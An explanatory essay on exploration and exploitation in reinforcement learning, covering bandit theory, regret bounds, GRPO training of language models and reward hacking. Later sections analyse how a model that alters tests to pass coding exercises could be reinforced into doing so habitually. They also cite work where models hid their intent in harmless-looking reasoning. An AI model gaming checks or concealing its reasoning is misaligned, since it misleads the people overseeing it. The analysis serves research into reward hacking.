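# Exploration and exploitation in learning agents, and why wide exploration can yield solutions that work but are hard to explain

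## How a learning agent explores, and what "hard to explain" can mean

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error, without being shown the correct action. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. The agent can repeat actions that have scored well so far (exploitation) or try actions whose value is still uncertain (exploration), but it cannot do both in a single choice. An agent that only exploits may settle into a mediocre habit, while one that only explores never uses what it has learned.

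The same trade-off arises for robots, game-playing programs and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A common claim about all of them is that wide exploration leads to solutions that work well but that people did not foresee and cannot easily explain. Most of the terms in that claim have more than one meaning.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot carries medicine from a depot to a clinic. At each moment it is in some state, here its position and the time of day. It takes an action, such as turning left at a junction. It then receives a reward: minus 1 point for every minute on the way, plus 30 points when it arrives. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, and training aims to make the expected return as large as possible. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field, give the standard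 formula, which in simplified notation is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, the third reward is multiplied by 0.81. The robot example uses γ = 1, so every minute counts equally.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines it as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. The policy can be a table for a toy problem, but in current systems it is usually a neural network.

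The robot has taken the main road a hundred times. The trip takes 24 minutes, for a return of 30 − 24 = 6. The robot has never used the canal path that leaves the same junction. From an old map, it estimates that the path would take 26 minutes and return 4. The path actually takes 18 minutes and would return 12. A robot that always picks the higher estimate will keep taking the main road and never correct its mistake, though one trip along the canal would be enough. But the path could just as well have ended at a locked gate, and the robot can't find out without risking a lower return.

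### Five ways to make it explore

In the crudest method, the agent picks from all available actions at random with probability ε (epsilon), and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. If there are k actions, it chooses each one except the favourite with probability ε/k. At ε = 0.1 with two routes, the robot takes the canal path on 0.1/2 = 5% of its trips. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* suggests a high ε early in learning and a lower one later. It also notes a weakness in the method, which treats every action except the best one alike. If the junction also had a steep flight of steps, with an estimated return of −20, the robot would try the steps as often as the path.

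Softmax sampling avoids this by tying each action's probability to its estimated return Q:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) ÷ Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ), summing over all available actions b.

The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in Q affect the robot's choice. At τ = 1, a gap of 2 points gives exp(−2) ≈ 0.14, so the robot takes the canal path 14% as often as the main road, or on about 12% of trips. It practically never tries the steps. At τ = 4, it takes the canal path on 38% of trips. Language models generate text with the same formula, replacing Q with the network's raw score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word).

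Temperature changes how an agent samples from its estimates. An entropy bonus changes what training aims at. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s).

An even split between two routes has entropy 0.69, a 95/5 split has 0.20, and a policy that always takes the same route has 0. Training then maximises the expected return plus β times the entropy. On the robot's present estimates, the 95/5 policy has an expected return of 5.9 and the even split 5.0. With β = 1, the totals are 6.10 and 5.69. With β = 2, they are 6.30 and 6.39, so the even split scores higher. In practice, β is hard to set. Yang and colleagues warn that too small a weight lets the policy become nearly deterministic and too large a weight makes it erratic. They also note that researchers have obtained strong language models both with and without the entropy bonus.

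A novelty bonus rewards the agent for trying unfamiliar options. A common version adds c/√N to an option's value, where N is the number of visits to it, including the one being considered. With c = 3, the main road on its hundredth trip gets a bonus of 3/√100 = 0.3 and totals 6.3, while the canal path on its first trip gets a bonus of 3 and totals 7. The robot now takes the path without any randomness. Bandit algorithms, which address the single-state version of the problem, use similar counts to limit regret, the reward lost while learning. It is much less obvious what to count for a language model. Some methods treat improbable tokens as novel, but Yang and colleagues observe that a model can raise that kind of score by producing incoherent text.

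The fifth method leaves the policy alone and simply draws from it more often. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. If a policy produces some behaviour with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The robot that takes the canal path 5% of the time has a 34% chance of taking it at least once in 8 rollouts and a 96% chance in 64 rollouts.

### Training a language model on answers that a program can check

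A language model fits the same scheme. Its state is the question plus the text it has written so far, its action is the next token, and its policy is the model itself. The reward is typically zero until the answer is complete. The robot may meet unexpected traffic, but Yang and colleagues point out that a language model's next state is just the old text with one token added, so all the randomness comes from the model's sampling.

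In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answers. The name comes from Lambert and colleagues, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025). A widely used algorithm for it is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In outline it works like this:

1. The training program takes a problem with a known answer and samples a group of rollouts from the current model.
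2. A checker gives each rollout a reward r, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program computes the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ, and gives each rollout an advantage, A = (r − μ)/σ.
4. It adjusts the network so that the tokens in above-average rollouts become more probable and those in below-average rollouts less so, with a cap on how much any one update can gain from the change.
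5. It repeats the cycle with the updated model.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a group of five answers, three right and two wrong, so the group mean is 0.6. The standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49, which gives each right answer an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. If only one answer in eight were right, its advantage would be 0.875/0.33 ≈ +2.65, more than three times as large. Rare successes therefore get the strongest push, whether they come from an ingenious proof or a lucky guess.

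If every rollout in a group is right, or every one is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. So a model has to happen to produce a right answer before this kind of training can make right answers more likely. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, describes filtering out groups whose advantages are all zero and replacing them.

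The method also assigns the same advantage to all tokens in a response, as *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) explains. A muddled step in a correct solution therefore becomes more probable along with everything else.

The best-known result of this training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, report that its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. They skipped the usual first stage, in which a model imitates worked examples, because they hypothesized that human reasoning patterns would limit exploration. The higher score shows that the training worked, but it does not by itself show that skipping this stage was the reason.

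### Why "a high exploration rate" has no single meaning

A real training run can explore by one measure and not by another, so the phrase "wide exploration" is nearly useless unless the measure is stated. In *Euston* (2026), a run that trained a model on true-or-false questions in mathematics had an entropy bonus of zero, so by that measure it did not explore. But it drew 8 rollouts per question, which the paper describes as the run's only source of exploration pressure.

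*Euston* also kept a very light KL penalty, a training term that penalizes a policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually an earlier version of the same model. In the estimate that *DeepSeekMath* uses, a token that has become twice as probable as under the reference adds a penalty of 0.5 − log 0.5 − 1 ≈ 0.19. *Euston*'s coefficient of 0.001 would reduce that to about 0.0002. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops the penalty altogether, specifically to encourage exploration. The penalty is thus another setting that affects exploration, but it controls how far the policy can move over the whole of training and does little to determine how varied its next ten answers will be.

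Even the number of rollouts is an ambiguous measure of exploration. *ZGCM-1* reports two set-ups, one with 24 problems and 16 answers each (384 rollouts per training step) and one with 384 problems and 8 answers each (up to 3,072). The first samples twice as many answers per problem, but the second gathers up to eight times as many rollouts per step, so which one explores more depends on whether exploration is measured per problem or per step.

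Perhaps none of these numbers measures what people usually mean by exploration. Yang and colleagues argue that most current methods vary a model's output at the level of tokens or single decisions, so many different-looking answers can follow the same line of reasoning. A hundred paraphrases of one proof would count as wide exploration by some of these measures.

### Discovery and reward hacking

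Designers rarely have a reward that captures exactly what they want, so they train on a proxy reward, a score that a program can compute, and hope it tracks the true reward, the outcome they want. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means getting a high proxy reward without achieving that outcome. A common example, which Yang and colleagues retell, is a boat-racing program that kept circling to collect the same bonus items and never finished the race.

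Suppose the delivery robot's software registers an arrival whenever the satellite signal places the robot within ten metres of the clinic. One day the robot stops behind the clinic's back wall, collects its 30 points and goes home with the medicine still on board, which is a reward hack. Another day it makes a legitimate discovery when it takes the canal path, which the dispatchers had thought impassable, and delivers six minutes early. Both solutions are unanticipated and score well on the proxy, so telling them apart requires checking whether the patient got the medicine.

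It is sometimes unclear whether a solution is a hack. If the quick route crosses a private garden, the parcel arrives on time, but the designers may still object, even though they never wrote down a rule against it. Calling the route a hack then requires judging what they intended, and they may not have decided.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes rewards based on checkable answers as more resilient to hacking than other kinds, but they can still be hacked. A checker that looks only at the final answer will also pass a correct answer that rests on bad reasoning, in which case the model is what Yang and colleagues call "right for the wrong reasons". They trace the celebrated Move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo to the same feature of sparse rewards, since the reward did not prescribe how to play.

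### Three complaints under one phrase

People who call a machine's solution hard to explain may mean that it breaks human convention. The canal path is puzzling in this sense, but only until a dispatcher looks at the travel times. Move 37 is a more striking example. Guo and colleagues have something similar in mind when they argue that imitating people keeps a model from "non-human-like reasoning pathways". Experts may take a long time to absorb such solutions, but breaking convention doesn't rule out a good explanation.

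People who call a solution hard to explain may also mean that the network behind it is opaque. A neural policy is a large collection of numbers, and inspecting them does not readily show why the policy acts as it does. This is as true of ordinary behaviour as of brilliant behaviour. A network that sends the robot down the main road every morning is no easier to interpret than one that found the canal route. We therefore can't attribute opacity to exploration without showing that networks become harder to interpret when their training explores more.

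The last meaning of "hard to explain" is that the available explanation is readable but false. Suppose the robot's software prints "avoiding traffic" whenever it takes the path, but the robot actually chooses the path when its camera detects wet pavement. An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the behaviour, and this one doesn't. Wetting an empty street would show this, because the robot would take the path even with no traffic to avoid. For language models, people usually look for an explanation in the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. Yang and colleagues cite work by Baker and co-workers in which heavy penalties on undesirable reasoning led models to hide their intent behind harmless-looking text. The cause there was pressure on the text itself, not a wide search.

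These complaints are easy to confuse in the case of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, but this doesn't show that free exploration makes a model's thinking inscrutable, because how readable a text is doesn't establish whether it is faithful. The model's high score also does not seem to have depended on the garbling. To address the readability and language problems, Guo and colleagues built another model, DeepSeek-R1, in several stages that began with conversational examples. An early version scored only 59.0% on the mathematics examination, against R1-Zero's 77.9%, which they attributed to the small number of examples. After further stages, including training for consistent language, the finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero. Its training differed from R1-Zero's in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at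 best.

The claim about wide exploration therefore combines three claims. The first is that exploration finds solutions that are better by the true reward, not only by the proxy. The second is that it finds unintended solutions, including reward hacks. The third is that it makes solutions harder to explain, in at least one of the senses above. Any of these can be true while the others are false. The third is the hardest to test, since a solution may be hard to explain simply because it is strong, however the agent found it. A fair test would compare equally good solutions from agents that explored more and agents that explored less.

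## What theory says about how much to explore

The robot's choice between the main road and the canal path is an example of the multi-armed bandit, the simplest problem in which exploration and exploitation conflict. A gambler stands before several slot machines, or arms, whose average payoffs differ and are unknown. Each pull pays some money and gives some information about that arm alone. Mathematicians have precise answers about how often the gambler should pull an arm that currently looks worse, but weaker answers for problems in which one choice affects the next.

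### Regret, and an example with two arms

The usual yardstick is regret, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, define as the expected loss from not always playing the best arm. If arm j has a mean payoff Δⱼ below the best arm's, and the gambler pulls it Nⱼ times in T steps, then

regret(T) = Σ Δⱼ × E[Nⱼ], summing over all arms.

A gambler chooses between two arms that each pay 1 or nothing. The better arm pays with probability 0.55 and the worse one with probability 0.45, so the gap Δ is 0.1. Pulling the worse arm 300 times gives a regret of 30. Choosing at random adds 0.05 to the regret at each step on average, for as long as the gambler plays.

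How fast regret grows matters more than its size at any moment. If it grows in proportion to T, the agent is still losing as much per step, on average, after a million steps as it did at the start. If it grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

### From patients to coins

The problem of how much to explore began in medicine. Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, defended using data, "however meagre", to guide action that must be taken before more data can be collected. A doctor choosing between two treatments with only a handful of results faces this problem. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) credits Thompson with introducing the bandit problem and Robbins with its modern form.

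Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, imagined tossing two coins of unknown bias and winning a dollar for every head. Robbins showed that keeping a coin after heads and switching after tails earns, in the long run, at most 17.2 cents a toss less than always using the better coin, whereas picking a coin at random and sticking to it can earn 50 cents less on average. But if the coins land heads with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, the switching rule earns 50.5 cents a toss, compared with 50 for random choice and 55 for the better coin. The rule never improves because it uses only the result of the last toss.

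Robbins's other rule uses the results of all past tosses. It tries each coin at certain toss numbers, which are fixed in advance and increasingly rare, and otherwise tosses the coin with the higher average so far. The forced trials could fall on tosses 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on for one coin and 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on for the other. They would take up 2% of the first 10,000 tosses and 0.2% of the first million. Robbins proved that the average payoff converges to that of the better coin. Because the trials never stop, both coins' averages converge to their true values. But the trials' share of the tosses approaches zero, and so does the average payoff lost to them per toss. The result holds for any two payoff distributions that have means, as long as the draws are independent. It doesn't establish how quickly the loss per toss shrinks.

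### The Gittins index

John Gittins solved a different version in the 1970s, in which later rewards count for less. The theorem, as Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, presents it, assigns each arm a number that depends only on that arm's own record:

index = the largest achievable value of (expected discounted reward until stopping) ÷ (expected discounted time until stopping),

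where the gambler may choose any rule for when to stop. Put another way, the index is the sure payment per step that would leave the gambler indifferent between taking it for ever and trying the arm first. Always pulling the arm with the highest index maximises the expected discounted reward.

Weber gives an example of a doctor choosing between drugs, with a discount factor of 0.9. A drug with only a few trials has an index of 0.5163, and one with more than twice as many trials has an index of 0.5156. The doctor should try the less-tested drug next because its index is higher. Its estimated chance of success is lower, but there is more to learn from it.

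The theorem also makes the calculation feasible. With two arms and up to 100 pulls in total, there are about 4.6 million possible records of successes and failures, and with ten arms about 3 × 10²². Calculating an arm's index requires only that arm's record, which has 5,151 possible values. Weber retells a story in which an eminent mathematician, asked about a solution to the bandit problem, replied that the problem was by nature unsolvable.

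The method requires strict conditions. The gambler must start with a probability distribution over each arm's payoff, pull one arm at a time, and discount future rewards. Arms must stay unchanged when they aren't pulled. *Gittins Allocation Indices* also restricts the method to discounted reward, and mentions published tables of the index for certain discount factors.

Even a strategy that maximizes expected discounted reward may never find the best arm. Suppose one arm pays a known amount and the other pays more on average, but the gambler doesn't know that. If the better arm has an unlucky start and its index falls below the known payment, the gambler switches to the known arm. The gambler then learns nothing more about the better arm, so, as Weber notes, it is optimal never to go back.

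### A floor under regret

Without discounting, an agent has to keep checking. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that in the long run regret must grow at least as fast as

ln T × Σ Δⱼ / Iⱼ, summing over the inferior arms.

Here Iⱼ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between arm j and the best arm, which measures how much evidence each pull of arm j gives, on average, that it is not as good as the best. For arms that pay 1 with probabilities p and q,

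I = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With p = 0.45 and q = 0.55, this is about 0.020, so the agent must pull the worse arm about 50 ln T times, for a regret of about 5 ln T.

The proof compares two worlds that differ only in how good the arm is. In one, the arm is worse than its rival, and in the other it is slightly better. A rule that pulls the arm too rarely collects too little evidence to distinguish the worlds reliably, so it will sometimes neglect the arm in the world where the arm is better. Any rule that does well in both worlds has to keep collecting evidence about the arm.

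The bound applies only to rules that do well whatever the payoffs are. Without that condition, a rule that always pulls the left arm would be a counterexample, since it has no regret when the left arm is best. Lai and Robbins also assume independent payoffs from a known family with one unknown parameter, such as coin flips, and the bound holds only as T goes to infinity. They construct rules that reach the bound under these conditions.

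So exploration should never end, but it should become very rare. At a million steps, the floor corresponds to about 690 pulls of the worse arm, or 0.07% of the total. The floor is higher when the arms' payoffs are closer. If the payoffs were 0.505 and 0.495, each mistake would lose a tenth as much, but the agent would need about a hundred times as many samples to detect the difference, so the floor would rise to about 50 ln T.

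### Four rules on the same two arms

**Explore-then-commit** pulls each arm m times, then keeps pulling the one with the higher average. Over 100,000 steps with m = 100, the trials add only 10 to the regret, but there is about an 8% chance of choosing the wrong arm, which adds nearly 10,000 more. The average regret is close to 800. With m = 500, the chance of a wrong choice drops below 0.1% and the average regret below 60. With m = 5,000, the regret rises to 500, almost all of it from needless trials. The best m depends on the gap and the length of the task, and the agent may know neither.

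**Fixed ε-greedy** never stops exploring. At ε = 0.1, it keeps pulling the worse arm on 5% of steps even after it has identified the better one. If the arms' mean rewards differ by 0.1, it loses an average of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 per step indefinitely.

Auer and colleagues proved that regret becomes logarithmic if ε falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the current step. With two arms and a gap of 0.1, a schedule close to the fastest-falling one their proof allows is fully random for about the first 1,000 steps, then explores at a rate of 10% at step 10,000 and 1% at step 100,000. The designer needs to know a lower bound on the gap to set the schedule.

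**UCB1**, short for upper confidence bound, needs no such knowledge. It works as follows:

1. Pull each arm once.
2. At every later step t, give each arm a score equal to its average payoff plus √(2 ln t / n), where n is the number of times the agent has pulled it.
3. Pull the arm with the highest score and update its average.

Suppose that after 1,000 steps the agent has pulled the better arm 800 times and the worse one 200 times, and that both averages match the true means. The better arm scores 0.55 + 0.13 = 0.68 and the worse one scores 0.45 + 0.26 = 0.71, so the agent pulls the worse arm, which shrinks that arm's bonus. An arm can have a high score because its average reward is high or because the agent has hardly tested it, and if the arm is poor, further pulls soon lower its score.

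For any independent payoffs between 0 and 1, Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1's regret after any number of steps is at most

8 Σ (ln T / Δⱼ) + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δⱼ.

In the example, this bound is 80 ln T + 0.43. Unlike Lai and Robbins's result, the guarantee holds at every T and does not require the agent to know the family of payoffs. But its constant is at least 16 times the one in the floor. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* lists a later refinement, KL-UCB, that matches the floor's constant.

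In **Thompson sampling**, the agent keeps a probability distribution for each arm that represents its belief about the arm's payoff. At each step it draws one value from each distribution, pulls the arm with the highest draw, and updates its belief about that arm. For payoffs of 0 or 1, the agent can start by treating every success rate as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, its belief about an arm's success rate θ is then proportional to θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ, with mean (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). With 11 successes in 20 pulls of one arm and 9 in 20 of the other, it picks the second arm about 27% of the time. With 110 and 90 successes in 200 pulls each, that falls to about 2%. The randomness fades as evidence builds up, whereas softmax sampling at a fixed temperature would keep choosing the worse arm at the same rate. Agrawal and Goyal, and separately Kaufmann and co-workers, later proved bounds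 on Thompson sampling's regret.

The table compares the losses on the two arms. The column for fixed ε leaves out the loss incurred while finding the better arm. The estimate for UCB1 is rough because it assumes that the observed averages equal the true means. It is based on the split of pulls at which the two scores are equal.

| Steps | Fixed ε = 0.1 | UCB1, guaranteed maximum | UCB1, rough estimate | Lai–Robbins floor |
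|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 553 | 25 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 737 | 88 | 46 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 921 | 173 | 57 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 1,106 | 249 | 69 |

The loss from fixed ε exceeds UCB1's guarantee only after roughly 195,000 steps, but UCB1 could have the lower loss sooner, because the guarantee is an upper bound. For about the first 7,100 steps, that bound is higher than the regret from pulling the worse arm every time. On the rough estimate, the loss from fixed ε exceeds UCB1's after about 24,000 steps. (The estimate for 1,000 steps lies below the floor because the floor holds only in the limit.) Fixed ε, though cruder, may well be better on a short task.

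Auer and colleagues also ran experiments, including one on these same payoffs, with 100,000 pulls averaged over 100 runs. Across seven sets of payoffs, a well-tuned decreasing ε was almost always best, but no single setting worked for every set, and performance dropped quickly with a poor one. A variant of UCB1 that also uses the variance of the payoffs did about as well in most cases without tuning, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

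Two changes to the problem would make more exploration worthwhile. The first is letting someone choose the gap to suit the length of the task. No rule can then guarantee logarithmic regret. Over 10,000 steps, a gap of 0.01 is hard to detect but can still reduce the total payoff by 100. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* shows that worst-case regret is at least of order √(AT) for A arms and T steps. The second change is letting the payoffs vary over time. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, treats fixed payoff distributions separately from payoffs set by an adversary, and the logarithmic results above apply to fixed distributions. If the canal path floods every spring, a robot that has almost stopped testing the main road will be slow to notice that the better route has changed. Exploring at a fixed rate ε, which wastes 0.005 a step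 when the arms don't change, would help it notice sooner.

### A corridor with twenty doors

In a bandit problem, one pull gives some evidence about an arm, but many tasks give no evidence until the agent has made a long series of right choices. Suppose the robot must pass through 20 doors in a row to get any reward. Each door has two buttons, one that opens it and one that sends the robot back to the start.

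An agent that presses buttons at random succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. A batch of 64 rollouts has a 0.006% chance of including a success. Raising ε, raising the temperature, or adding an entropy bonus of the kind used in language-model training doesn't help, because these methods only make the choices more random. Until its first success, the agent has no reward it could use to distinguish good buttons from bad ones.

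The failures do carry information, however, because they show which button sent the robot back. An algorithm called R-max makes use of this by being optimistic about whatever the agent hasn't tried:

1. It counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state.
2. It treats any action with too few tries as if it led to the highest possible reward for ever.
3. It plans the best route under that assumption and follows it.
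4. Once an action has enough tries, it replaces the optimistic guess with what actually happened.

In the corridor, one try per button is enough because the doors always respond in the same way. The robot heads for untried buttons and presses each wrong one at most once, so it fails at most 20 times and gets through by the 21st attempt. If the doors were unreliable, it would need several tries per button, but the number of poor steps would still grow only polynomially with the number of states and actions. By contrast, the number of attempts random search needs grows exponentially with the number of doors.

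Count bonuses, such as the c/√N that led the robot to the canal path, apply the same idea in a weaker form. The agent adds the bonus to the reward and plans with the total. Planning is essential because a bonus at door 15 has to make the right button at door 1 more attractive, or the robot will never get there. With a discount factor of 0.95, a bonus of 1 at door 15 is worth about 0.49 at door 1.

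Optimism works here because the corridor has only 20 doors and the robot keeps coming back to them. Suppose instead that a wrong button led into another corridor, which branched again at every door. There would be about a million possible endings, all untried and equally promising, and optimism would do no better than guessing. Language models are closer to this case, since their state is all the text so far and two attempts soon reach different states. Count-based methods for large problems therefore have to group similar states, and the result depends on which states the designer treats as similar.

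In principle, an agent could compute the ideal amount of exploration by planning over everything it might learn, as the Gittins index does for bandits. But in a multi-step problem, each action changes which choices come next, so the agent can no longer assess its options one at a time. With 20 states, two actions and any state as a possible successor, the agent's record contains 800 separate counts, and an exact plan must account for every way they could change. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, call the optimal learning problem intractable and propose approximating it with local bandit problems, whose indices take relatively little computation. Designers of large systems have to rely on approximations, usually with weaker guarantees or none.

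### What the mathematics takes for granted

All these results assume that the reward measures what matters. Suppose the delivery robot can stop behind the clinic's back wall for a return of 13 or deliver the medicine for a return of 12. Delivering the medicine then counts as a mistake, because it earns less of the proxy reward. An agent with logarithmic regret would deliver the medicine on a smaller and smaller share of trips, and every theorem about the agent would still be true. Robbins warned in 1952 against "optimum solutions of the wrong problems", though he had statistical methods in mind.

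The results also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In UCB1's theorem, the worst possible outcome is a payoff of 0, after which every arm is still available. In the corridor, a wrong button sends the robot back to the start. If one button instead dropped the robot into the canal, R-max would treat that button as promising until the robot had pressed it. Lai and Robbins thought clinical trials a "more worthy setting" for bandits than slot machines, but in a trial each pull of the worse arm gives a patient the worse treatment. On the rough estimate above, UCB1 would do this to about 250 of the first 1,000 patients, and about 25 fewer would recover than if all had received the better treatment, a loss that regret measures in the same way as lost coins.

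Regret also doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow the agent's reasoning. UCB1's choices are easy to explain because each comes from comparing two scores that anyone can recompute. A neural network that pulled the same arms would have the same regret. Theory can therefore show how much exploration is useful for a given reward, but not whether the resulting behaviour is safe, explainable, or what the designers intended.

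## Why a wider search can find solutions nobody intended

A delivery robot that stops behind the clinic's back wall earns 13 points and returns home without delivering the medicine. There is a theoretical argument that an agent is more likely to learn tricks like this if it explores more, and that what it learns will be harder to explain. Parts of the argument are simple arithmetic, but others rest on assumptions that could easily be false.

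### From rare accident to habit

Suppose a language model cheats on a coding exercise in one rollout out of a thousand, say by altering the tests that check its program. The chance of at least one cheat in n rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is 0.001. This gives 1.6% for a group of 16 rollouts and 6.2% for a group of 64. The first cheat takes an average of 63 groups of 16 to appear, or 16 groups of 64. Both come to about a thousand rollouts, so discovery depends on the total number of rollouts and not on how the training program groups them. A long run with small groups will almost certainly find the cheat too.

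Temperature can matter more than the number of rollouts. If the cheat depends on a single choice between two options, doubling the softmax temperature raises its probability from 0.1% to about 3.1%, and the chance of seeing it at least once in 16 rollouts rises to 39%. A cheat that takes many correct steps gains less and may become rarer, because a higher temperature also makes errors in the other steps more likely.

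The same arithmetic applies to honest solutions, so which kind of success the search is likely to find first depends on which is more probable under the current policy. On an exercise so hard that the model solves it honestly once in 100,000 attempts, the cheat is a hundred times more common, and a wider search will probably find it first.

Training then reinforces what the search has found. For GRPO, the algorithm that compares each answer with the others in its group, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give the advantage of a right answer as

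A = √(n₋/n₊),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the group. A lone success therefore has an advantage of √15 ≈ 3.9 in a group of 16 and √63 ≈ 7.9 in a group of 64. The content of the answer doesn't enter the formula, so a cheat that passes the tests gets as much credit as an honest solution in the same group. It gets the most credit on exercises that the model can't yet solve. If half the group passes, a cheat's advantage is only 1.

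The figure of 7.9 is misleading on its own because the loss is an average over the group. After dividing by the group size, a lone success has a weight of 3.9/16 ≈ 0.24 in the smaller group and 7.9/64 ≈ 0.12 in the larger one. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives the total size of the advantages in a group of G answers as 2G√(p(1 − p)), where p is here the share of right answers. Right answers account for half of that total, so dividing by G gives the same two weights. Quadrupling the group size halves the effect of each lone cheat but makes a group nearly four times as likely to contain one. If every honest attempt fails, the average push towards cheating across all groups, including those with no cheat, roughly doubles from 0.0039 to 0.0078 per group.

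Dividing by the standard deviation causes this doubling. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) omits the division because it inflates the advantage of rare successes. Without the division, a lone success has an advantage of 0.94 in a group of 16 and 0.98 in a group of 64, and the average push per group is almost the same (0.00094 and 0.00098). A larger group still finds the cheat sooner but no longer pushes the model noticeably harder towards it.

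Reinforcement can also compound, because a more probable cheat appears more often and so is reinforced more often. If the cheat's probability doubled after every group of 16 rollouts that contained it, the cheat would account for more than half of all rollouts after about 130 groups on average. Nearly half of that time would pass before the first cheat appeared, but the rise from 6% to over 50% would take only about four groups, so the habit would seem sudden to someone watching the run.

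Real updates are less regular. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when a group contains only one success, the update is noisy because it depends on that single example. The update may strengthen an irrelevant feature of that answer as much as the cheat itself. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that more rollouts per prompt made hacking happen earlier in coding experiments, but that a model's initial hacking rate did not by itself determine when hacking took over.

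Wang and colleagues were mainly concerned with lucky guesses. On a four-option question, a model that only guesses will get about 4 of 16 answers right. If it gets one right, it has done worse than chance, but that answer still receives the maximum advantage of 3.9. They also sorted about 7,400 mathematics problems from a training set and found that 56% had answers from a limited range. For problems whose answers are whole numbers from −10 to 10, a random guess is right one time in 21, so a model that only guessed would produce at least one right answer in 54% of groups of 16 and 96% of groups of 64.

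Wang and colleagues then trained a small model with a method that gives every right answer the same advantage, regardless of the other answers in its group. The model averaged 36.6% over eight mathematics tests, compared with 34.2% with GRPO. Nearly all of the gain came from tests with a limited range of answers, as expected if lucky guesses were holding GRPO back. But DAPO, an existing variant of GRPO, reached 36.3%, so the result is only weak evidence for that explanation.

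### Choosing the best of many candidates

When an agent or its designer keeps the highest-scoring candidate, errors in the score affect the choice. Suppose several routes are each worth 10 points, but measuring a route adds 3, adds nothing or subtracts 3 with equal probability. A single route scores 10 on average. The highest score among two routes averages 11.3, among four 12.4, and among eight 12.9. The highest-scoring route usually has a positive error, and measuring more routes gives more chances of a large one.

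Random errors of this kind are fairly harmless, because a designer can retest the winner and see its average fall back to 10. But a loophole gives the same wrong score every time, so the robot behind the clinic's wall would score 13 on every retest.

Suppose 90% of the robot's candidate routes use the main road, for a return of 6, and 9.9% use the canal path, for a return of 12. The remaining 0.1% end behind the wall after 17 minutes. They score 30 − 17 = 13, but their true return is −17 because the medicine never arrives. The robot generates candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

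| Candidates | Chance that the winner is a false arrival | Average score | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| 32 | 3.2% | 11.8 | 10.9 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 12.1 | 10.2 |
| 256 | 23% | 12.2 | 5.4 |
| 1,024 | 64% | 12.6 | −6.6 |

Up to about 30 candidates, a wider search mostly helps the robot find the canal path, and the average score and average true return both rise. Beyond that, the average score keeps rising while the average true return falls. The turning point depends on the invented probabilities, and there might not be one. If the false arrival scored 11 instead of 13, it would score lower than the canal path. A wide search would then protect against the loophole, since a search over 64 candidates would choose the false arrival less than once in 10,000 tries.

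*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

### Almost every proxy ranks some policies wrongly

Skalse and colleagues also asked when a proxy can mislead at all. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

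J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under each reward. Switching from π to π′ is then an improvement by one reward and a loss by the other. The definition applies to a given environment and a given set of policies.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the proxy never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one, even though it gives no reward for the kitchen.

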